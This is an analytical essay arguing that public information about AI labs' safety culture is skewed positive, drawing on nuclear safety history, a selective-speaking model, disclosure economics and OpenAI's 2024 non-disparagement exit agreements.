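# Why public information about safety culture at AI labs is skewed positive

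## What safety culture is and how outsiders learn about it

Safety culture is what people in an organisation do about safety when it conflicts with speed, money or status, as distinct from its written policy. The term comes from nuclear power and is now common in arguments about the companies that build the most capable AI systems. When Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, one of his complaints was about the company's "safety culture", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*.

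Outsiders rarely see an AI lab's safety culture directly. They judge it from the public record, meaning everything they can read about the lab: company documents, staff statements, news reports, leaks, court papers and ratings. The claim at issue is that the culture looks better in this record than it does to insiders.

### A term from the nuclear industry

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. The panel left the meaning fairly open until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives nuclear plant safety issues, as an overriding priority, the attention "warranted by their significance". The IAEA's 2016 definition, which ICRPaedia's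 *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, no longer mentions nuclear plants. Other industries have their own definitions, and none is universal. The loosest one listed in *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail safety body RSSB, is "the way we do things around here".

INSAG wanted every operator to have a policy statement putting safety above production, but it did not think a statement proved much. It predicted that everyone in the industry would read its description of a good culture and reply, "But this is what we do already". Attitudes are intangible, so the panel told assessors to look for tangible signs and supplied pages of questions. Do staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available? When safety delays a restart, do managers use the delay to emphasize that safety comes first? Can anyone name a promotion that depended on a person's attitude to safety? A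 reader of the operator's published policy could answer almost none of these. INSAG suggested talking to staff at several levels.

Outsiders also got the safety culture behind Chernobyl partly wrong, and their first account was too kind to the reactor's designers. INSAG, an IAEA panel of specialists, based its 1986 report on what Soviet experts presented at a meeting in Vienna. Those experts put almost all the blame on the reactor's operators and did not mention a fault in the control rods, which could increase the reactor's power just when operators were trying to shut it down. Staff at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, had noticed the fault in 1983. When more information came out, INSAG reexamined the accident and found that some of the acts it had listed as violations had broken no rule. For instance, the supposed ban on running the reactor below 700 megawatts did not exist. INSAG still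 thought the operators had behaved badly, but it now found a deficient safety culture among designers and regulators too. It conceded that its first account would have been different if the Soviet side had revealed how the rods behaved.

### Policy, research and models are separate things

INSAG's second look at Chernobyl turned up another problem: many of the requirements of a safety culture seem to have existed in Soviet regulations, and nobody enforced them. AI companies have their own equivalent of such rules, the frontier safety policy, in which a developer sets out how it will keep severe risks from its most advanced models at an acceptable level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

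A lab's culture can differ greatly from its stated policy. In mid-2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team, set up to work out how to keep much more capable future systems under control. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That figure comes from press reporting, not from OpenAI's accounts. If it is roughly right, it is better evidence of OpenAI's culture than the pledge was, because it reflects how the company divided computing power that other teams also wanted.

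Conversely, a small lab might have no published policy and still have engineers who halt a training run because a junior colleague is worried. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, describes culture as what allows a junior operator to override a senior one when safety demands it.

Research output is also distinct from safety culture. A company can employ a first-rate team that publishes on detecting deception in AI models, while the people who ship products ignore its advice. A model's safety is also weak evidence about the people who built it. A model may be harmless because it is too weak to do much damage, and a careful lab may find and report a dangerous flaw in its own product. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, in a passage that appears in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advised investigators to look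 for places where behaviour contradicts stated values and then ask what drives the behaviour. Outsiders can find plenty of an AI lab's stated values but can observe much less of its behaviour.

### The labs and some vocabulary

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, use "frontier models" for the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a frontier lab is a company that trains them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, covers nine companies:

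- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT
- Anthropic, which makes Claude and whose founders came from OpenAI
- Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini
- Meta
- xAI, Elon Musk's company
- Mistral, in France
- Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, in China

The institute found no public reports of whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. These companies may have few problems, or information about their problems may rarely become public.

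A *system card* is the document a lab publishes with a new model, describing the model's abilities and limits and the tests the lab ran. A *risk report* is a lab's argument about how much danger its models pose and whether its safeguards are adequate. An *outside evaluator*, such as METR, is an organisation outside a lab that tests the lab's models or reviews its safety claims. A *whistleblower* is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger through an internal channel, to a regulator or to the public.

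### What an outsider can read

| Source | Who writes it | Who can block it | What it can show about culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company documents | Employees, on the company's behalf | Managers, lawyers, communications staff | Promises, and whether the company later weakens them |
| Staff posts and interviews | Current employees, under their own names | The employer, through contracts and press rules | What people feel able to say while still employed |
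| Resignation statements | Departing employees | The former employer, through exit agreements | A first-hand verdict from someone who chose to leave |
| Leaks | Unnamed insiders, usually through reporters | The employer, by tracing sources; editors | Particular events and documents, often without context |
| Court papers | The parties, their lawyers, judges | The parties, by settling or going to private arbitration; judges, by sealing files | Internal records and testimony on whatever the dispute is about |
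| Ratings | Researchers at outside groups | The companies, by withholding information | Differences in disclosure and in known incidents |

Company documents make up much of the record, and companies control them more tightly than any other part of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the firm's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish; OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Even without interference, a system card doesn't include its author's opinion of management. David Robinson says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches. He quit in October 2026 and argued in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken", according to the TechCrunch story behind Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*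 (2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

Outsiders can learn more about culture from documents by comparing successive versions. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. These changes let outsiders see how the companies behaved under competitive pressure.

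Current staff put their names to what they post, which makes their statements easier to check and probably makes the staff more careful. In September 2026 several Anthropic employees publicly endorsed a departing colleague's warning that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, treated it as news that the endorsers still worked there. The endorsements show that Anthropic staff can say such a thing in public, but not how the company decides when a safety team's concerns conflict with a launch date.

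Leaks get closer to that. In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accused management of putting the race above safety in an Axios story, which The New Voice of Ukraine relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. The number of leaks is harder to interpret than their content. The Future of Life Institute counts few leaks as a good sign, reasoning that a healthy company deals with problems internally, but leaks would also be scarce if staff were afraid to speak out.

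An advantage of court papers is that the other side can answer them. An AI engineer at Google DeepMind has told a UK employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work, and Google disputes his account. Such filings are allegations until a judge rules, and some fail. In another case on the institute's list, a judge dismissed all three claims of a Google sales employee who said the company had retaliated against her for whistleblowing.

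Raters rely on the sources described above, so their ratings share the same weaknesses. The institute sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, and five answered. It had to assume that official reports were truthful, and it acknowledges that its method may undervalue things that are hard to measure, "such as safety culture". It would count as good evidence an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but it lists no such survey for any of the nine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the published policies of twelve developers, gives eight of them 10% or less for risk culture. xAI got 50%, partly because it committed to possibly survey its employees about future developments in AI. A rater who works from documents cannot find out whether xAI ran that survey.

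Outside evaluators could in principle learn more, since some of them see unpublished material. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information, which rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. When a lab does grant deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. As a long-term vision, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine whole organisations, with access to governance records and staff interviews, which is close to what INSAG recommended for nuclear plants.

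### What "skewed positive" means

A lab's public record is skewed positive when someone who takes it at face value thinks better of the lab than someone who saw what insiders see. This can be true of a good lab or a bad one. A well-run lab's record can be skewed positive if its staff know of faults that never become public, and so can the record of a lab with terrible press if conditions inside are even worse. The definition assumes a reader who takes the record at face value because one who already discounts company statements may end up with an accurate view, or one that is too harsh.

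Public information about a lab can be skewed even if the lab never lies. If favourable facts reach the public more often than unfavourable ones, readers will think too well of the lab even when every sentence they read is true. Lying would make the skew worse, and some allegations point that way. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that chief executive Sam Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". Two later board members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, wrote that they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports both sides.

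Public information is skewed positive only if bad news is less likely to get out than good news. General secrecy is a separate but legitimate concern, and Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. But a company that hides good and bad news alike does not necessarily benefit. When the Future of Life Institute scored whistleblowing policies, it gave zero points wherever it had no information, so DeepSeek and Z.ai averaged 0.0 out of 10, although they may have policies that are not public.

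Some labs do play down the dangers of AI, but that criticism concerns what they say about the technology, and a lab can warn loudly about AI while giving a flattering account of its own conduct. In February 2026 Anthropic published a safety report that found "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in its latest model, while continuing, as Tech Brew (2026) complained, to develop more powerful ones. Publishing the finding was useful to everyone, and it probably also helped the company's reputation, since a firm that warns about its own product looks conscientious. A reader still would not know whether anyone inside had argued for delaying the release, or what happened to them. Olson (2026) also questions labs' talk of safety in an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimating that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

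### Why it matters to someone with a job offer

A safety researcher choosing an employer has more at stake in the public record than most of its readers do. Labs compete for these researchers partly on their reputation for safety. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, for much the same job, and Lazzaro took the move as a sign that commitment to safety was becoming a factor in hiring. But culture is what economists call an experience good, meaning that buyers learn its quality only by using it. After six months in the job, a researcher could easily answer many of INSAG's questions. By then they have turned down other offers and perhaps moved city, and their presence on the staff may reassure the next candidate.

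A skew does more damage to this decision if it varies between labs. If public information made every lab look better by the same amount, a candidate could still rank the labs correctly, and would go wrong only on whether to join any of them instead of a university or a government institute. If the amount varies, because one lab has stricter contracts than another or answers its critics more aggressively, the ranking goes wrong too, and the candidate may pick the lab that is best at keeping its former staff quiet.

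## How selective reporting changes what outsiders believe

Suppose a lab employs 1,000 people and 400 of them think its safety culture is poor. If 2% of those critics and 10% of the other 600, who think well of the lab, say so in public, outsiders hear from 8 critics and 60 supporters. An outsider who reads all 68 statements, each of them truthful, will find that about 12% are negative, although 40% of the staff hold a negative view.

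The general formula needs three quantities. Let q be the share of insiders with a negative view of the lab. Let s_neg and s_pos be the speaking rates of negative and positive insiders, meaning the probability that a person with that opinion states it publicly. Then:

negative share of public statements = q·s_neg / (q·s_neg + (1 − q)·s_pos)

With the numbers above, this is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.06), or 11.8%. The speaking rates affect this share only through their ratio. If both rates doubled, the outsider would have 136 statements to read instead of 68, but 11.8% would still be negative. So a lab whose staff talk a lot does not necessarily have a more accurate reputation than one whose staff say little.

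### Working back to the true share

An outsider who knew the ratio of the speaking rates could undo the distortion. The easiest way is to work in odds. In the example the odds of a negative statement are 8 to 60. Positive insiders speak five times as often as negative ones, so the outsider multiplies the 8 by five and gets 40 to 60, which is the true split. As a formula, with m for the negative share of statements:

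q = m·s_pos / (m·s_pos + (1 − m)·s_neg)

The answer depends heavily on the ratio:

| s_neg compared with s_pos | Negative share of statements if 40% of staff are negative | True negative share if 8 of 68 statements are negative |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 6% | 57% |
| One fifth | 12% | 40% |
| Half | 25% | 21% |
| Equal | 40% | 12% |
| Double | 57% | 6% |
| Five times | 77% | 3% |

In the bottom two rows, the skew is negative. If 10% of the critics but only 2% of the contented staff speak, outsiders read 40 negative statements and 12 positive ones, and they think much worse of the lab than its employees do.

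Outsiders can also rank labs in the wrong order if critics are less likely to speak publicly at some labs than at others. Suppose only 20% of staff at a second lab are critical, but they speak publicly at the same rate as their colleagues. Its public statements are then 20% negative, against 12% at the first lab, so a job candidate who compares the two will prefer the first lab, even though the share of critical staff there is twice as high.

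Knowing a lab's headcount is not enough to estimate how many of its staff are unhappy. In the first lab, 932 people said nothing. The true negative share is 0.8% if all of them are content and 94% if all of them are unhappy. The 68 statements are consistent with any share in between, and an outsider can narrow the range only by learning or assuming something about the silent people.

The skew could plausibly run in either direction. Contracts and career worries lower s_neg. But journalists look for critics, which raises s_neg, and contented employees may see no reason to post anything, which lowers s_pos. Finding out which effect is larger requires evidence beyond the arithmetic.

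### A case where researchers could estimate the speaking rates

Online auctions are one of the few settings where researchers have estimated these rates. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) studied 51,062 rare-coin sales on eBay from 2002. About 99% of the ratings buyers left were positive, which is hard to reconcile with the number of fraud complaints about online auctions at the time.

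Buyers and sellers on eBay could rate each other, so the researchers counted the sales in which both, only one, or neither left a rating. They then estimated what mixture of opinions, and what rates of leaving ratings, would be most likely to produce those counts. They had to assume that traders either rated honestly or stayed silent, and they proved that without some such restriction the problem has no unique solution, however much data one collects.

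Their baseline estimates for buyers were:

- 81.5% were satisfied, and 82% of these left a rating.
- 17.4% were mildly dissatisfied, and fewer than 2% of these left a rating.
- 1.1% were very dissatisfied, and 41% of these left a rating, though the margin of error on that last figure is wide.

Combining the two unhappy groups gives a speaking rate of about 4%. At that rate, the formula predicts that 1.1% of ratings will be unfavourable, close to the 1.0% that eBay displayed. So almost a fifth of buyers were unhappy, even though the ratings made nearly all of them look satisfied.

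Retaliation seems to have been part of the reason. In a more detailed model that used the timing of the ratings, Dellarocas and Wood found that unfavourable feedback made the other trader more likely to leave unfavourable feedback in return, and that favourable feedback made mildly dissatisfied traders less likely to complain. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2008), where Dellarocas worked, pointed out that patients who fear a lawsuit from their doctor would inflate ratings in the same way.

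The eBay pattern might hold at AI labs, but the ratio does not carry over, because the stakes for a critic are much higher and nobody has comparable data. If lab staff behave like the eBay coin buyers, the public critics will be few and fairly harsh, and people with moderate complaints will hardly appear at all. A job candidate would not hear from the employee who thinks management is well-meaning but overrules the safety team whenever a launch is close.

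Biased ratings can still be useful. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay's own data and found that after 25 transactions a buyer could identify a seller's type with more than 95% accuracy. This is possible because good and bad sellers still get different ratings, and the difference becomes clear with enough of them. I would not expect a job candidate to judge an AI lab as accurately, because resignation letters are rarer than eBay sales and each is published under different contracts and pressures.

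### Why hiding bad news might fail

Economists have a good argument that sensible outsiders would read a company's silence as a bad sign, so companies would gain little from keeping quiet. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of apples in opaque boxes. The seller knows how many apples each box holds, and he may stay silent but may not lie. If he says nothing about a box, the buyer should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying "at least three".

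The same logic applies to a lab. In a simple example, five labs have each run an anonymous staff survey on safety culture, with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the best. Each lab can publish its true score or keep quiet, and each wants readers to think as well of it as possible. Readers know that every lab ran a survey and that the five scores are 1 to 5, but not which lab got which score.

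1. If no lab publishes, readers can only assume the average, 3. The labs that scored 4 and 5 are better than that, so they publish.
2. Readers now know that the silent labs scored 1, 2 or 3, and assume 2. The lab that scored 3 publishes.
3. The remaining average is 1.5, so the lab that scored 2 publishes.
4. Only the lab that scored 1 is still silent, and readers know exactly what its silence means.

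Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981) proved a general version in *Good News and Bad News*. In the case of the five labs, the proof is that any lab can publish its exact score, so no lab has to accept a reputation worse than its score. Rational readers are right on average, so the average reputation must equal the average score. If no reputation is below the true score, none can be above it either, so each lab's reputation equals its score.

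If AI labs and their readers behaved like this, a positive skew could not last. Labs with good safety cultures would publish the evidence, and readers would take any refusal to publish as a sign that the evidence was bad. No law would need to require disclosure, though a law against lying might be necessary. Grossman thought the result held even for a monopolist selling to first-time customers.

### Where the argument breaks down

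In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) reviewed evidence from markets such as healthcare, education and finance, and concluded that unravelling often does not happen in practice. Each of its assumptions is open to question, and several look especially weak for AI labs.

**Readers may not know whether the lab has the information.** In the example, everyone knew that every lab had run a survey. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would withhold information that could not harm their firm's earnings, and one answer is that a firm with bad news can pass for a firm with no news. Suppose there are ten labs and only five have run the survey, again with one lab at each score from 1 to 5. The other five have nothing to publish but would average 3 on the same scale. If the labs that scored 1 and 2 keep quiet, seven labs are silent,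 and their true average is (5 × 3 + 1 + 2) / 7, or about 2.6. Unravelling stops at this point because the lab that scored 3 does better by publishing, while the labs that scored 1 and 2 do better by staying silent.

Even fully rational readers now overrate two labs, but they also slightly underrate the labs that never ran a survey, so their estimates are right on average. A reader who draws no conclusion from a lab's silence gives all seven silent labs a 3 and estimates the whole group's average at 3.3, when it is actually 3.0. His view of the group is skewed positive even though every published score is accurate.

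**Publishing may harm a lab.** A lab might worry that rivals would use a survey result in recruiting, or that plaintiffs would use it in court. Suppose the five labs all have surveys, and publishing harms each of them as much as losing 1.2 points of reputation would. The lab that scored 5 still publishes, and then the lab that scored 4 does too. Readers now estimate that the silent labs score 2. The lab that scored 3 would be left with 1.8 if it published, so it keeps quiet, and three labs with quite different cultures end up looking the same. For AI companies the harm is sometimes real. An account of how staff argued over a dangerous capability could expose both trade secrets and the capability itself.

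**A contract may require silence.** If a former employee has signed away the right to criticise the company, readers cannot infer much from the fact that she hasn't criticised it. A believer in unravelling could reply that a lab with nothing to hide could cancel such contracts and announce it, and readers could then hold it against any lab that refused. I think this reply has some force once the contracts are public knowledge, but before then readers don't know to ask about them.

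**Readers cannot check most claims about culture.** Grossman limited his result to statements that a third party could cheaply verify, such as a count of apples. He gave a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world as an example of one that could not be verified. "We take safety seriously" has the same problem. A good lab may be unable to set itself apart from a bad one, because the bad lab can publish the same sentence. Grossman suggested that warranties could sometimes help, since a buyer who cannot judge a car's construction can still see whether it breaks down. It is hard to think of a warranty for safety culture that a new employee could claim on.

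**Readers cannot tell whether they have seen everything.** Milgrom noted that his result holds only if buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also showed that if buyers can take in only a limited number of facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones, and a suitably suspicious buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. Long system cards and risk reports are open to this kind of selection. A lab could fill one with true, favourable material and still leave out a meeting where managers overruled the safety team.

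People also want different things from a lab. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, showed that when products have several qualities and customers disagree about which ones matter, a firm may reveal nothing even if disclosure is free. A lab recruits safety researchers, but it also recruits engineers who want to ship quickly and raises money from investors who want a return. Proof that the safety team can stop a launch would attract some of these people and put off others.

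### Do readers discount silence enough?

All these failures can occur even when readers are perfectly rational and only lack information. Real readers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory with a game much like the five-lab example. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to another player, the receiver, who then guessed it. The sender could not lie. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for higher guesses.

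Senders in the experiment had few excuses for staying silent. Receivers knew that the sender had the number, revealing it was free, and no contract prevented it. In theory, senders will reveal everything except perhaps a 1, and receivers will guess 1 when a sender stays silent. A receiver who draws no conclusion from silence would guess 3. If senders hide only 1s and 2s, and do so equally often, the best estimate is 1.5.

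Senders revealed the favourable numbers and withheld the unfavourable ones, so unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers were not sceptical enough and guessed too high when the sender stayed silent, so it made sense for senders to hide low numbers. The senders seem to have understood this. When Jin and colleagues asked them what they expected receivers to do, their answers were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld.

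Players were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback on how their guesses had turned out. I find this the most worrying part of the result for someone choosing an employer. A player in an experiment can go through many rounds in an afternoon and learn what silence usually means. A researcher may join three or four AI labs in a career, and will probably never find out what the ones they turned down were like inside. A lab's communications staff, however, see how the public reacts to every announcement and refusal to comment.

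The comparison is imperfect because the players in the experiment were guessing numbers for small sums, while a safety researcher with a job offer has weeks to think and friends to ask. Some of these researchers are also naturally suspicious and could easily read too much into a lab's silence. But many players failed to see through selective disclosure in a game much simpler than judging an AI lab, so we can't assume that readers will do so automatically.

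### What an outsider should see if the skew is real

The speaking-rate model predicts that if critics speak less often than satisfied staff, any method that collects everyone's opinion should give a more negative picture than the opinions people volunteer. In the opening example, if all 1,000 employees answered a confidential survey, 40% of the responses would be negative, compared with 12% of public statements. If the survey were more favourable than the public statements, they would be skewed negative.

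If speaking became safer for critics and their speaking rate rose from 2% to 10%, the number of negative statements in the model would rise from 8 to 40 even though the lab had not changed. A burst of criticism after a company relaxes its contracts is therefore weak evidence that the company has got worse, and better evidence that the earlier quiet was misleading. Comparing former and current staff is a poorer test of the model. Former staff are freer to talk, but unhappy people are also more likely to leave, so former staff would probably sound more negative even if everyone spoke at the same rate.

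The number of complaints is also an unreliable measure of conduct. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a wrongdoer who can threaten to punish whoever reports him. If the authorities act on every report and on nothing else, he can infer from any intervention that someone reported him, and threaten to retaliate whenever they intervene. Reports may then stop altogether. The paper recommends encouraging complaints first and increasing enforcement afterwards. At a lab where staff fear retaliation, complaints would probably rise when protection improves, even if conduct improves too.

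The Future of Life Institute lists no reassuring staff survey for any of the nine companies it covers. Perhaps none of them has run one, or perhaps some have and didn't like the results. Either way, unravelling has not begun for this kind of evidence. If it worked, the labs with the best cultures would publish evidence that outsiders could check, the middling ones would follow, and only the worst would hold out.

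If Dye's explanation is right, only some of the silent labs have something to hide. When a regulator or an auditor makes every lab answer the same question, the previously silent labs should on average give worse answers than the labs that had already published, though a few should do better than expected. If cost is the main obstacle, cheaper ways to publish, such as a standard survey that every lab runs, should lead decent labs to publish voluntarily.

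The forced answers would also show whether readers had been too trusting. For readers who discount silence correctly, good and bad surprises will balance out. In the ten-lab example, they expect the silent labs to score 2.6, and on average the labs do. Readers who treat silence as uninformative expect 3 and are disappointed by about 0.4 points. This test requires questions fixed in advance, because leaks and lawsuits come from people looking for damaging material and would disappoint almost any reader.

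## Agreements that forbid criticism

A lab can use contracts to make its critics speak less often, though some kinds of contract do this much more selectively than others. Four kinds are easy to mix up, partly because a company can put all of them in one document:

- A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids someone to reveal specified information, whether it is favourable or not.
- A non-disparagement agreement forbids negative statements about the company, even if they are true and already public.
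- A general release is a promise not to sue. The employee gives up legal claims against the company, for instance over discrimination or wrongful dismissal. In its ordinary form it does not limit what anyone says.
- A concealment clause forbids someone to reveal what is in the agreement, or even that it exists.

What a former employee can safely say depends on which of these they signed. These are the usual answers, although the wording of a particular contract can change them:

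| Statement | NDA | Non-disparagement | General release alone | Concealment clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criticism that a newspaper has already printed | Usually allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| "I left over safety" | Allowed without confidential details | Risky | Allowed | Allowed, unless it covers the reasons for leaving |
| "Managers halved the safety team's computing power" (not public) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
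| "Managers doubled the safety team's computing power" (not public) | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| "I signed a non-disparagement agreement" | Usually allowed | Usually allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

An NDA blocks both good and bad news about the computing power, whereas a non-disparagement agreement blocks only the bad news. In the earlier example of a lab with 8 public critics and 60 public supporters, an NDA that halved both groups' speaking rates would leave 4 critics and 30 supporters, so about 12% of the statements would still be negative. A non-disparagement agreement that halved only the critics' rate would leave 4 critics and 60 supporters, so about 6% would be negative.

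NDAs are less neutral in practice, because the company can waive them. Under OpenAI's 2024 exit terms, a former employee could disclose confidential information with the written consent of the chief operating officer, who would presumably approve favorable disclosures more readily than critical ones.

Concealment clauses stop readers from correcting for any of this, because readers don't know that former staff have promised to keep quiet.

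### The OpenAI exit papers

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in the same week of May 2024, and outsiders wondered why former employees were saying so little about the company. On 17 May the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper offered an explanation. She had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees, and she wrote that it banned them from criticising the company "for the rest of their lives", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Even acknowledging that the NDA existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or who later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

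Vested equity is pay that an employee has already earned, and people in the technology industry usually think of it as theirs. Employees who leave routinely lose their unvested equity. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over AI safety in 2026, left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He made a real sacrifice, but losing unvested equity this way does not require an unusual contract.

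Vox then published the papers themselves. In the covering letter, OpenAI (2024) told leavers with vested units that they had to sign "a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. Piper reported that a similar line appeared in the paperwork for new employees, and that nobody she spoke to had given it much thought. They had little reason to, since a release of claims normally just settles who can sue whom. The one OpenAI sent had 25 numbered paragraphs, and several of them restricted speech:

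- The leaver agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This had no end date.
- The leaver agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. If one of those people told anyone else, the leaver was liable.
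- Confidential information included OpenAI's "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies".
- If the leaver broke the agreement, OpenAI could claim damages, with no stated limit, and take back the equity.
- Disputes went to private arbitration, where the loser would normally pay the winner's legal costs.

In return, the leaver kept the equity that had already vested.

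The definition of confidential information covers most of what an outsider would want to know about safety culture. It includes practices, so it would cover a former engineer's account of how often managers overruled the safety team. The arbitration clause also kept most disputes out of public court records.

The wording did not make clear whether saying "I left over safety" would count as derogatory, or as calculated to harm. It was also unclear whether a former employee could repeat a newspaper's criticism. Read literally, the concealment clause covered the agreement's terms and not its existence, so saying "I signed something" might have been safe, but few people would have wanted to risk their savings on that reading.

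Departing employees also had little time to get advice. The letter gave them 60 days, but the release became void if they did not sign it within seven. Piper reported that OpenAI refused one employee's request for an extra week. When another asked for two more weeks, a company representative warned that not signing could affect their equity.

After a third employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign, OpenAI changed its threat. It told him in new papers that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which a private company's staff can turn their equity into cash. OpenAI could bar him from these sales without cancelling any units, but equity he could not sell would be of little use to him.

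### Altman's response and the release

On 18 May Altman apologised in a post. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, even if someone refused to sign. He wrote of the provision that threatened to do so, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Four days later Piper reported who had signed the documents. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter in his earlier role as general counsel, along with the head of personnel. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman had signed documents in April 2023 for the holding company that handled staff equity. According to Piper, these documents let the company cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed and decide who could take part in a sale. The first page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas,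 LLC* (2023), which bears the same date, puts the company's duty to develop safe AI above any obligation to make a profit.

Gizmodo took the signatures as a sign that Altman knew. They don't prove it, because chief executives sign long documents that they haven't read closely. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed the problem about a month before the story broke. So the threat was in OpenAI's documents for about five years, whether or not Altman knew.

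Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was also removing the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and releasing former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Piper later wrote, in a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, that the exception covered Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic.

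Under the original agreement, only a document signed by both sides could change its terms, but OpenAI sent the releases by email. Some people were told that the company did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. Others were released only from the non-disparagement clause and the non-solicitation clause, which stops a leaver from poaching staff or clients, and they still had to keep confidential information secret.

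### How an unused threat can silence people

Even if Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's vested equity, the threat to take it could have mattered. When such a threat works, people sign and keep quiet, and the company has nobody to punish. The lack of cancellations is therefore consistent both with the threat having silenced everyone and with nobody having taken it seriously.

Suppose a departing employee has $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 5% chance that publishing a critical blog post would cost her all of it. The expected cost of the post is $100,000, and she earns nothing by writing it. She also can't check her 5% estimate, because employees who left earlier have promised not to discuss their terms.

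The clause may have been unenforceable. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, which relies on press reports of the contracts, argues that courts generally reject surprise terms and require each side to get something new in exchange. OpenAI was offering people what they already owned. But a departing employee with seven days to decide would have had to risk losing that argument in an arbitration where she paid half the costs.

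One signer, who later worked at METR, commented under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that, as far as they could recall, fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They were pretty sure it had never occurred to them that OpenAI could take back the equity. The agreement probably still affected them, because they wanted "a reputation for abiding by things I signed", so that labs would trust them with confidential information. If this is typical, even an unenforceable agreement keeps conscientious people from criticizing a lab, including some who go on to evaluate labs from outside.

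The same person thought that ordinary confidentiality did more to suppress criticism than non-disparagement clauses did. An NDA already covers anything an employee saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. They also mentioned that labs can informally make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and that many researchers want to be seen as neutral experts. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement and told the press he had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership.

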